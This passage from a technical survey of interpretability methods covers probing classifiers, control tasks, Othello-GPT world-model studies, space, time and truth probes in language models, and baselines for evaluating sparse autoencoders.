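The researcher runs many inputs through a finished network and records one layer's activity for each, leaving the network's weights alone. With n inputs and d units, the recordings form a table A with n rows and d columns. Another table, Y, lists the true value of the variable for each input, for example the latitude and longitude of a named city. A common linear probe, ridge regression, finds the weights W that minimise

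‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in its training data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The researcher then tests the probe on inputs that played no part in its training. For a numerical variable, the usual score is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

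R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. Probes that predict categories are usually scored by accuracy.

Researchers make choices at every step, starting with the type of probe. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the network's activations. A nonlinear probe, usually a small network with one hidden layer, can also detect nonlinear combinations, but it may carry out part of the computation that the researcher hopes to find in the network. Researchers often probe every layer and report the best result. They also choose how to label the variable, which baseline to compare the score with, and whether to hold out random test items or whole groups, such as all the cities in one country.

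### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed an early remedy for over-powerful probes. The paper studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that assigned each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can get them right only by memorising a tag for each word. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

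| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform indistinguishably on the real task. But the large nonlinear probe learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

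Using selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer gives the probe an advantage in accuracy because word identity, a strong clue to part of speech, is easier to read from that layer. A probe on an untrained version of the network reached 96.3% accuracy, nearly matching the trained second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Whether training seems to have improved the second layer therefore depends on the measure.

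*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a network's activity does not help a probe learn random labels. Its prompt-based method reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. If a layer separates different words well, any random function of the words is easier to learn from it, so accuracy on the control task reflects the layer as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activity. This measure penalizes a probe's complexity and does not require the researcher to tune the probe for selectivity.

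Researchers still use control tasks, but a control rules out only the shortcut it was designed for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching, which copies activity from one run of a network into another, will succeed with a given state from a model's written reasoning. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the study includes a control that shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the study's main layers did better than their controls.

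### Othello-GPT

The best-known probing result about a world model concerns the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc flips every opposing disc that lies in a straight line between it and another disc of the same colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show the state of the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million randomly generated games, each written as a list of squares. The network never received a board or the rules and was trained only to predict the next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without the games that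 begin with it. That network's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The accuracies below are for the best layer in each case.

| Network | Linear probe (%) | Nonlinear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| Trained | 79.6 | 98.3 |

Always guessing "empty" would give about 53%, so the probe's score on the untrained network is already respectable, as it was for sentiment with the random version of BERT. The comparison answers the worry that the nonlinear probe works out the board by itself, because the same kind of probe did barely better than a linear one when given moves scrambled by an untrained network. The difference of almost 24 points between the trained and untrained networks is good evidence that training produced the representation.

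Li and colleagues split pairs of activity and square at random into training and test data. Positions from the same game could therefore appear in both, which could have inflated these scores because neighbouring positions have most of the board in common. Later studies held out whole games and still decoded the board almost perfectly, so this overlap cannot explain the main result.

To find out whether the network uses the representation, Li and colleagues changed it. They chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activity x in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black:

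x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L is the mismatch between the probe's output and the desired board, and α is the step size. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise still receive information about the original board. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and wrongly included moves. The average was 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game could reach, it was 0.06 against 2.59. The network's predictions followed the altered board even where it could not have seen anything similar in training, which is much better evidence of use than any probe score.

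### Whose disc is it?

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear because their linear probes did poorly. This conclusion depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy, against 75% with black and white labels.

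The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black if mt = 1 and white if mt = −1. No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, and if the four combinations are equally common, the product is uncorrelated with either one. A linear probe for black and white will therefore fail on a network that represents both m and t perfectly.

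Trying several labellings is a forking path, but it cannot by itself produce 99.6% accuracy on held-out games. The choice of labelling does affect whether the representation is called linear or nonlinear, because that description depends on both the network and the labels. Nanda and colleagues make a similar point about physics. If a neuron's activity were the square of a distance, a researcher could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

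Their untrained baseline is less reliable. The probe on the untrained network scored only 34–37%, about half of what Li and colleagues had found and less than it would have scored by always answering "empty". It was probably a poor fit, so comparing the trained network with this baseline exaggerates how much training added.

The new labels also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector in the direction of "mine", "theirs" or "empty", whereas the earlier method adjusted activity in many small steps. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, as few as the earlier method, and erasing one left 0.02. If the probe had found a direction that merely correlated with the board, adding it would probably not have changed the predicted moves so precisely.

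The network could also find legal moves without first computing the full board. From about halfway through the game, it often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Simpler cues may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. But interventions on late positions still worked, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the network may combine several methods.

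A smaller network can represent the board without using it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained a one-layer version that played legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could decode the board from this network about as well as from the first layer of larger networks, but interventions showed that the network did not rely on the board representation to choose moves, whereas a four-layer version did.

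### Other models trained on Othello

If the task is responsible for the board representation, other architectures should learn that representation too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Llama-2 and Mistral, on Othello games. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

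Yuan and Søgaard learned a mapping from one model's activity to another's and measured how similar the results were, rather than decoding the board. The similarities ranged from about 69% to 97%, which they interpret as strong evidence that the models learn a common board. The measurement doesn't establish this, because two models that process the same list of moves could have similar activity if both encode which moves occurred and how far the game has gone. The comparison includes no untrained models to show how much similarity that would produce. The models they compared had also trained on only 20,000 games and still predicted illegal moves in roughly a quarter to a third of synthetic positions. The study is good evidence that many architectures can learn the game, but the evidence for a board representation still comes mainly from Othello-GPT.

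### Floor, ceiling and headroom

An untrained network shows what random processing preserves. It doesn't show how much of a variable someone could predict from simple facts about the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. Let T be the variable, I the full input and O some simpler information contained in it. The floor is the best R² that any predictor could get from O:

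floor = 1 − (average variance of T given O) / (variance of T).

The ceiling is the same quantity with I in place of O, and the headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. The probe's result then becomes a share of the headroom:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For categories such as the squares of a board, Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

In Othello, the moves determine the board completely, so the ceiling is 1. For the floor, Garg trained a predictor on who placed a disc on each square and when, but without working out any flips. It was right about 80% of the time. The linear black/white probe scored 0.74, which gives

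(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30.

A predictor with no access to the network does better than this probe, so the probe's accuracy is not evidence of anything beyond disc placement. The nonlinear probe recovers (0.89 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 45% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. With mine/theirs labels, a linear probe scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81 and recovered 92% of the gap (calculated from unrounded scores).

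The 45% is an underestimate for the black/white labels. Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues, and describes the results as lower bounds. If the nonlinear probe had reached Li and colleagues' 98.3%, the share would have been over 90%. The gap between 45% and 92% therefore depends a lot on how many examples each probe needs. The mine/theirs probe needs fewer, which is still a reason to think that its labels are closer to the network's own format.

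The floor also depends on what the researcher counts as simple. Garg tried three sets of information, each containing the previous one. The percentages are the share of the headroom that each probe recovered.

| Information behind the floor | Floor | Linear, black/white | Nonlinear, black/white | Linear, mine/theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| Also whether the square was among the last four moves, and its distance from the latest | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 96% |
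| Also who placed a disc there, and when | about 0.80 | −30% | 45% | 92% |

A researcher who chose the first baseline could report that the linear black/white probe decoded part of the board, while one who chose the third could report that it decoded nothing. The choice of baseline hardly affects the mine/theirs result. A predictor that roughly estimated flips would set an even higher baseline, but Garg did not test one.

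The ceiling matters when even the full input leaves the variable uncertain. In another experiment, Garg trained transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies. To weight the studies properly, a transformer had to infer how much their true effects differed. A probe for the total weight scored 0.64 on data like the training data, but only 0.40 on data where sampling error played a larger part. This looks as if the representation had got worse. But the floor and ceiling were 0.01 and 0.82 for the original data and 0.09 and 0.47 for the new data, so the shares were

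(0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78

(0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82.

The transformer's activity captured about as much of the available information as before. The new data simply contained less of it.

### Maps and timelines

Probe results are harder to interpret for real language models than for Othello-GPT, because nobody can compute a ceiling on probe accuracy from the input. A city's name does not determine its location without some knowledge of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave the Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. On held-out places, R² rose from 0.88 for the smallest model to 0.91 for the largest. For the death years of 37,539 historical figures, it rose from 0.79 to 0.84. Nonlinear probes did only slightly better, if at all. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded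 that the models had learned linear representations of space and time, which they called basic ingredients of a world model.

They also described how a probe could succeed even if the model contained no map. Suppose the model has a separate direction in its activity for each country. A linear probe could weight each direction by that country's average latitude, which would place every city at the centre of its country. The geography would then come from the probe's training labels, since the model would encode only which country each city is in. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated that a predictor given only each place's country reaches an R² of about 0.96, higher than any of the Llama-2 probes.

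To test this possibility, Gurnee and Tegmark held out one whole country at a time. For each place, they calculated the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random predictions would give 0.5. In the largest model, the share rose from 0.07 with an ordinary split to 0.16 with the country held out. The probes tended to put the held-out countries in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence for a map, but acknowledged that a hierarchy of regional categories could also produce it.

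"Language Models Represent Space and Time" also reports that some single neurons tracked location or date without any training on coordinates. Fixing one "time neuron" in the smallest model at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a song, a film and a book appeared. This suggests that the model uses some information about dates, but doesn't show that it has a timeline.

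### New York City and the spelling of names

Garg calculated a baseline for these probes by training predictors only on short sequences of letters from each name. These predictors reached an R² of 0.61 for the coordinates of places worldwide. The Llama-2 probes closed between 70% and 77% of the gap between this baseline and an R² of 1, so the models clearly add something beyond the spelling of the names.

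The results differ for New York City, where Gurnee and Tegmark found their lowest scores, 0.22 for the smallest model and 0.36 for the largest. They suggested that sufficiently large models might form detailed maps of individual cities. However, predicting location from spelling alone scores 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). Names in the city often contain boroughs or numbers that indicate the location, and larger models may just be better at using these cues. When Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole boroughs, their measure of error rose to 0.43, close to the 0.5 expected from random predictions. The probes therefore provide almost no evidence of a map of the city.

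### What word associations already contain

Barenholtz used static word embeddings as a more demanding comparison. A static embedding is a list of numbers for a word, computed from which other words tend to appear near it in a large body of text, and it is the same in every sentence. Barenholtz averaged the embeddings of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the result. On Gurnee and Tegmark's data, R² was between 0.50 and 0.59 for coordinates and between 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death.

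Such averages cannot distinguish places or people with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, each about one place or person. The next table compares the methods on the items that have an article vector. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller language model than Llama-2-7B.

| Source of the numbers | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death |
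|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 |
| Article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 |

How close the fixed article vectors seem to come to the language models depends on the score. By R², the vectors equal Pythia on coordinates and nearly equal Llama-2 on year of death. By median error, Pythia's coordinate predictions are about twice as precise as those from the vectors, and Llama-2's year-of-death predictions are about three times as precise. R² squares each error, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent count for more than many moderate mistakes.

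The article vectors also have an advantage over the language models because they come with the right place already identified, whereas a model has to work out which place a name refers to. They were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Barenholtz presents them only as proof that fixed associations can support most of the decoding once the right entity is known, not as a fair competitor.

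### Within countries and across continents

A map should show where places are within a country, as well as which country they are in. To test this, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true locations, then correlated the remainders. The correlations were 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude with Llama-2, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 with averaged GloVe word vectors. Llama-2's predictions order places within a country better than GloVe's do, but not well.

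The weak ordering is partly due to the probe. Nearly all the variation in coordinates is between countries, so getting the order right within countries barely reduces the total error that the probe is trained to minimise. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activity that a linear function could predict from the country, and trained a new probe on the rest. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53, so the activity contained information that the standard probe had used poorly. When Barenholtz also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. This is some of the best evidence in the study that Llama-2 has geographical information beyond countries and simple word averages.

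Every method did much worse when whole continents were held out. Llama-2's R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average. The article vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68. With whole historical periods held out, Llama-2 still scored 0.19 for year of death, while the static vectors scored below zero.

These failures count against the idea that a linear probe simply reads coordinates from an internal globe. They are weaker evidence that the network has no map at all. A network might arrange places sensibly but in a curved or stretched form, and a probe trained without examples from the Americas would have to extrapolate how that part of the arrangement corresponds to longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark's results for held-out countries fit this possibility, since the probe predicted relative positions more accurately than absolute ones.

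### Truth

Transfer between datasets can be a better test than accuracy within one, because cues in the wording often do not carry over. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark reported that a single direction in a language model's activity separates true statements from false ones. Garg computed baselines for their data using only the words and letters in each statement. For statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, these baselines predicted truth with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a probe trained and tested on those statements gives very little evidence that the model represents truth.

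But when Garg trained the wording-based predictor on the number statements and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translation, its accuracy was 49%, no better than chance. The published probes reached 97%, which closes 94% of the gap between the predictor's accuracy and perfect accuracy, or (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49). Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations also transferred to negated statements about translation, with 96% to 99% accuracy against a baseline of 50%. These results are hard to explain by vocabulary.

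A probe's success depends on its training statements. Probes trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements scored 7% in one model and 55% in a larger one. The wording-based predictor scored 0%, because every cue it had learned predicted the wrong label. Probes trained only on positive statements about cities scored 75% and 37% on the negated ones. Training on both a statement type and its opposite seems to help the probe find something closer to truth than to a feature of the wording. The evidence therefore supports the existence of a direction that carries over between some topics, but it doesn't show that every accurate truth probe has found it.

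### Pain and emotion

Researchers have used similar methods to look for internal states. Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) found a direction that distinguished descriptions of pain from other sentences in 25 language models. On their main set, the AUC, which is the probability that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random comparison sentence, was between 0.91 and 1.00. Barenholtz's averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences, but were much worse at telling pain from intense positive experiences, which the language models could do.

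Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories whose writer was told not to name the emotion. This rule excludes a word like "grief" but not words like "funeral" and "tears" that usually accompany it. Barenholtz tested averaged word vectors on stories from an independent replication that followed the same rule. The vectors picked the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% by chance. Decoding emotions from such stories is therefore poor evidence that a model represents an emotion as anything more than a cluster of related words. Both original studies also reported that changing the models' internal activity changed their behaviour, which a comparison with word vectors can neither explain nor rule out.

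### Two readings of the model's advantage

Language models do better than static vectors in most of these comparisons. Barenholtz accepts that this could be because the models have learned richer word associations than fixed vectors can hold, or because they have a different kind of structure, such as a map.

Most of Llama-2's advantage over averaged word vectors comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. This supports the explanation based on associations. Places in the same country share a language, institutions and neighbours, so better associations should improve this kind of sorting. When Barenholtz removed the part of Llama-2's activity that static vectors could predict, R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

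Two results suggest that Llama-2 has a map. Its errors are much smaller than those of the article vectors, and it orders places within countries even after Barenholtz removed both the country and the static associations. The contrast between a map and associations may also be too sharp, because places that are close together share more vocabulary, and associations learned from enough text could add up to something like a map. If representing location only means carrying information about it, then both the language models and the static vectors represent it. The comparison between them undermines the further inference that successful decoding shows a model of the world that goes beyond associations.

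The appropriate floor depends on the claim being tested. Comparing a model with spelling tests whether it adds anything to the input, while comparing it with article vectors tests whether it adds anything to existing associations. With spelling as the floor, Llama-2-7B recovers 70% of the headroom for places worldwide. With the article vectors' 0.79 as the floor, the share would be roughly (0.89 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or 48%. However, the article vectors don't meet Garg's definition of a floor, because they contain knowledge from Wikipedia that isn't in the name. Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe scores and, if several are reasonable, reporting them all.

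Higher scores on the same lists of names will not show whether a model has a map or a set of associations. Barenholtz suggests using items whose described location or date conflicts with what their names and usual associations imply, so that the two explanations predict different answers.

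## Extracting features with sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a variable that the researcher has thought of and labelled. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. They re-express a layer's activity using a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these items latents, and usually have a language model write a short description of what activates each one. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported latents for DNA sequences and legal terms in a small transformer, and other groups have since trained SAEs on much larger models. Convincing descriptions alone don't show what a model has learned, because SAEs also produce latents with such descriptions when the network's weights are random or when parts of the SAE's dictionary are random.

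### How an SAE works

Sparse autoencoders are based on the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and activating only a few at a time. If this is right, single units would respond to several unrelated features, so researchers would have to look for directions instead.

Let x be the list of a layer's activations at one token (a word or part of a word). The standard SAE computes

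z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d,

where z has one entry per latent. The encoder, Wₑ and bₑ, decides which latents are active and how strongly. The decoder adds up their directions, which are the columns of W_d, to reconstruct x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total activity of the latents. Olshausen and Field's objective for photographs had the same two parts. Researchers fix the length of each decoder direction at 1, because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every zⱼ and lengthening the directions to compensate.

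The method used to enforce sparsity has side effects. Suppose a single latent with value z has to reconstruct activity of size a along its direction. With a sparsity penalty of λz, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. If a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the latent's value is 0.9, which understates the feature by 10%. Several newer designs avoid this. TopK keeps the k most active latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports that, on artificial languages with known grammars, SAEs trained with the λz penalty consistently failed to find interpretable latents, although other SAEs in the study could find latents for parts of speech.

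The researcher also chooses the dictionary's size. As it grows, one latent can split into several, so that a latent for "bank" becomes one for investment banks and another for river banks. A specific latent can also absorb part of a general one. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may not activate on "short" because a latent for "short" already covers that case. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with between 16,000 and a million latents on Google's Gemma 2 models. Larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions and explanation scores but more absorption and poorer separation of related concepts, so the best size depends on the measure.

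The number of latents active at once, usually between 20 and 200, also matters. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate entry for every activation pattern, so it could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token and still explain nothing.

Even with all these settings fixed, the dictionary depends on the seed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that often fewer than half of the latents recur when a researcher retrains an SAE with a different seed. Frequently active latents with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets the standard that independent training runs on unlimited data should yield approximately the same dictionary, apart from the order and sign of its items. Claims about a whole dictionary can be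 more robust. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), individual latents differed between SAEs trained from three starting points, but the study's results, which used properties of the whole dictionary, were nearly identical.

### How a language model scores an explanation

SAEs have far too many latents for people to describe by hand, so language models usually write the descriptions. A model reads passages that strongly activate a latent and describes what they share, such as "words expressing kindness". A model then receives the description with new passages, only some of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The description's score is the accuracy of these predictions or a similar measure, such as the AUC.

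The researcher also has to choose which latents to sample, whether to leave out those that are almost never active, which passages to show, which language model to use and what it should predict. In a test called detection, the model predicts which passages activate the latent. In another, called fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate the latent.

A high score means a short description predicts when the latent is active. A latent that responds only to the word "the" can score almost perfectly. The score therefore doesn't show whether a latent represents a concept the network computed or just a word already in the text.

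### SAEs on networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether explanation scores depend on the network having learned anything. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights). For each size, they trained SAEs on the layers of five versions:

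- the trained model
- the model at the start of training, before it had learned anything
- a model whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place (the embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input)
- a control in which every occurrence of a token received a new random embedding, so that the input carried no consistent information about the text

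Each SAE used the TopK design, with 32 active latents and 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions. Heap and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each one.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped at every depth, while the control stayed near chance. The randomised versions also tended to resemble the trained one on reconstruction measures. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results, as did varying the dictionary size and the number of active latents on a smaller model. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The dictionary also grew, from about 33,000 latents to 262,000, so the gap may have narrowed because of the larger network, the larger dictionary, or both.

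The choice of random network also matters. Networks with re-drawn weights resembled the trained network more closely than the network at initialization did, probably because they kept the scale of the trained weights. This makes them a harder test for a metric, but the network at initialization is still the better baseline for measuring what training added.

Heap and colleagues expected the latents themselves to differ, and measured this with token entropy. If a share pᵢ of a latent's activity falls on token i, the entropy is

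−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

It is 0 for a latent that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Neither this measure nor the explanation score is enough alone, but together they separate the three kinds of network:

| Network | Explanation scores | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises with depth |
| Random weights | Similar to trained, especially in larger models | Mostly low, with no comparable rise |
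| Trained, with noise as input | Near chance | High throughout |

Latents in a random network can be described well because most of them track one or a few tokens. Latents in the deeper layers of a trained network respond to more varied tokens and can still be described well. Heap and colleagues call the entropy analysis preliminary, since a latent can respond to many tokens without representing anything abstract, as the noise control shows.

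### Why random networks yield interpretable latents

Text is already sparse. A language has tens of thousands of words, but only one occupies each position, and most topics come up rarely. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z lists the few features present and D holds their directions. A random matrix W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z.

Only the directions have changed, so an SAE that could recover z from the input can also recover it from the output. A language model can describe what the SAE recovers because z already consisted of words and topics.

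This argument covers a single multiplication, but a real layer also contains nonlinear functions. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with ReLU units, the output was still easy to re-express sparsely. The output was almost as easy to re-express sparsely when the input was unstructured noise. Random networks may therefore create some apparent sparse structure as well as preserve the structure in their input. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers. Noise that looks sparse would not explain the good descriptions, though. The noise control scored near chance, which suggests that good descriptions depend on consistent information about the text.

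On this account, a random network's latents accurately describe information about words that is present but not learned.

### Random dictionaries on trained networks

An SAE can also wrongly describe a trained network in terms of directions the network doesn't use. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined this using artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and built each data point from about 20 of them. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and number of active latents, then counted how many true features had a closely matching latent.

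When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. A feature that is active a few times in a million contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction error, so training does little to make the SAE learn it.

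Rarity is only part of the explanation. When all features were equally common, the same three designs explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK matching 3 of the 3,200.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when its directions are wrong, as a two-dimensional example shows. If a dictionary has 36 directions spaced 10 degrees apart, any activation pattern lies within 5 degrees of one of them. A single latent can then reconstruct the pattern with an error of at most sin 5°, or 9% of its length, which is less than 1% of the variance, whichever directions the network uses. No dictionary can cover a space of thousands of dimensions so densely, but choosing 160 latents out of 73,728 also leaves a great deal of freedom.

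TopK was the exception, recovering 99.9% of the features when they were equally common and 43% when they were not. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on the number of active features for each data point allows fewer alternative solutions.

They then turned to layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, whose true features are unknown. They compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds with random parts. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (an angle of at most about 37 degrees). A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine what activates each latent.

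The best of the three on each measure had a reported explanation score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On sparse probing, which tests how well the single most suitable latent predicts a labelled concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On causal editing, they were 0.73 and 0.72. This test changes latents to alter one fact and leave others intact, for instance making the model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still giving its language as French. The score averages success at the intended change and success at leaving the rest alone.

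The best baseline differed from one measure to the next, and the individual results are less uniform. These are for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

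The 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can change during training but must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the latents can learn a lot within the limit. Korznikov and colleagues also tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to 0.31, and the causal editing score fell only to 0.68. Small adjustments to random directions can evidently raise this score substantially.

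The causal editing score fell from 0.72 for the trained SAE to 0.55 with a completely frozen decoder. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail at the intended change but leave everything else intact. The frozen decoder's improvement over that baseline was therefore about a quarter of the trained SAE's. On Llama-3-8B, the test barely distinguished frozen from trained SAEs. One frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and scored no better than chance on sparse probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

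Sparse probing has a different weakness. It selects the best latent from tens of thousands, and for almost any concept, some random latents will correlate with it. The frozen decoder's score of 0.69 shows how high a score selection alone can produce. Similarly, the best few of 4,096 noise maps can look like grid cells.

Explanation scores did distinguish one baseline, the frozen encoder, from the fully trained SAE. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. The trained SAEs were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The experiments therefore support the conclusion that a high score on these measures is weak evidence until the researcher knows what a partly random dictionary would have scored, but not the broader claim that random dictionaries match trained ones.

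On real activity, TopK's frozen versions also scored close to the trained one, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that its advantage was an artifact of the artificial data. That doesn't quite follow, because if these measures cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features, similar scores don't show whether TopK did. TopK also had an advantage on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features.

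The same problem occurs with image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on one existing similarity measure. The study's own matching scores and one other measure distinguished the trained SAEs from both baselines.

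### From enrichment to ablation

Rejecting random latents is a minimum requirement, and a measure can meet it without showing that the latents it accepts do what their descriptions imply. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this on four SAEs, trained on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. It assigned each latent a concept, namely the next token that became most common, relative to its usual frequency, when the latent was active. The ratio is the latent's enrichment:

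P(next token is C | latent active) / P(next token is C).

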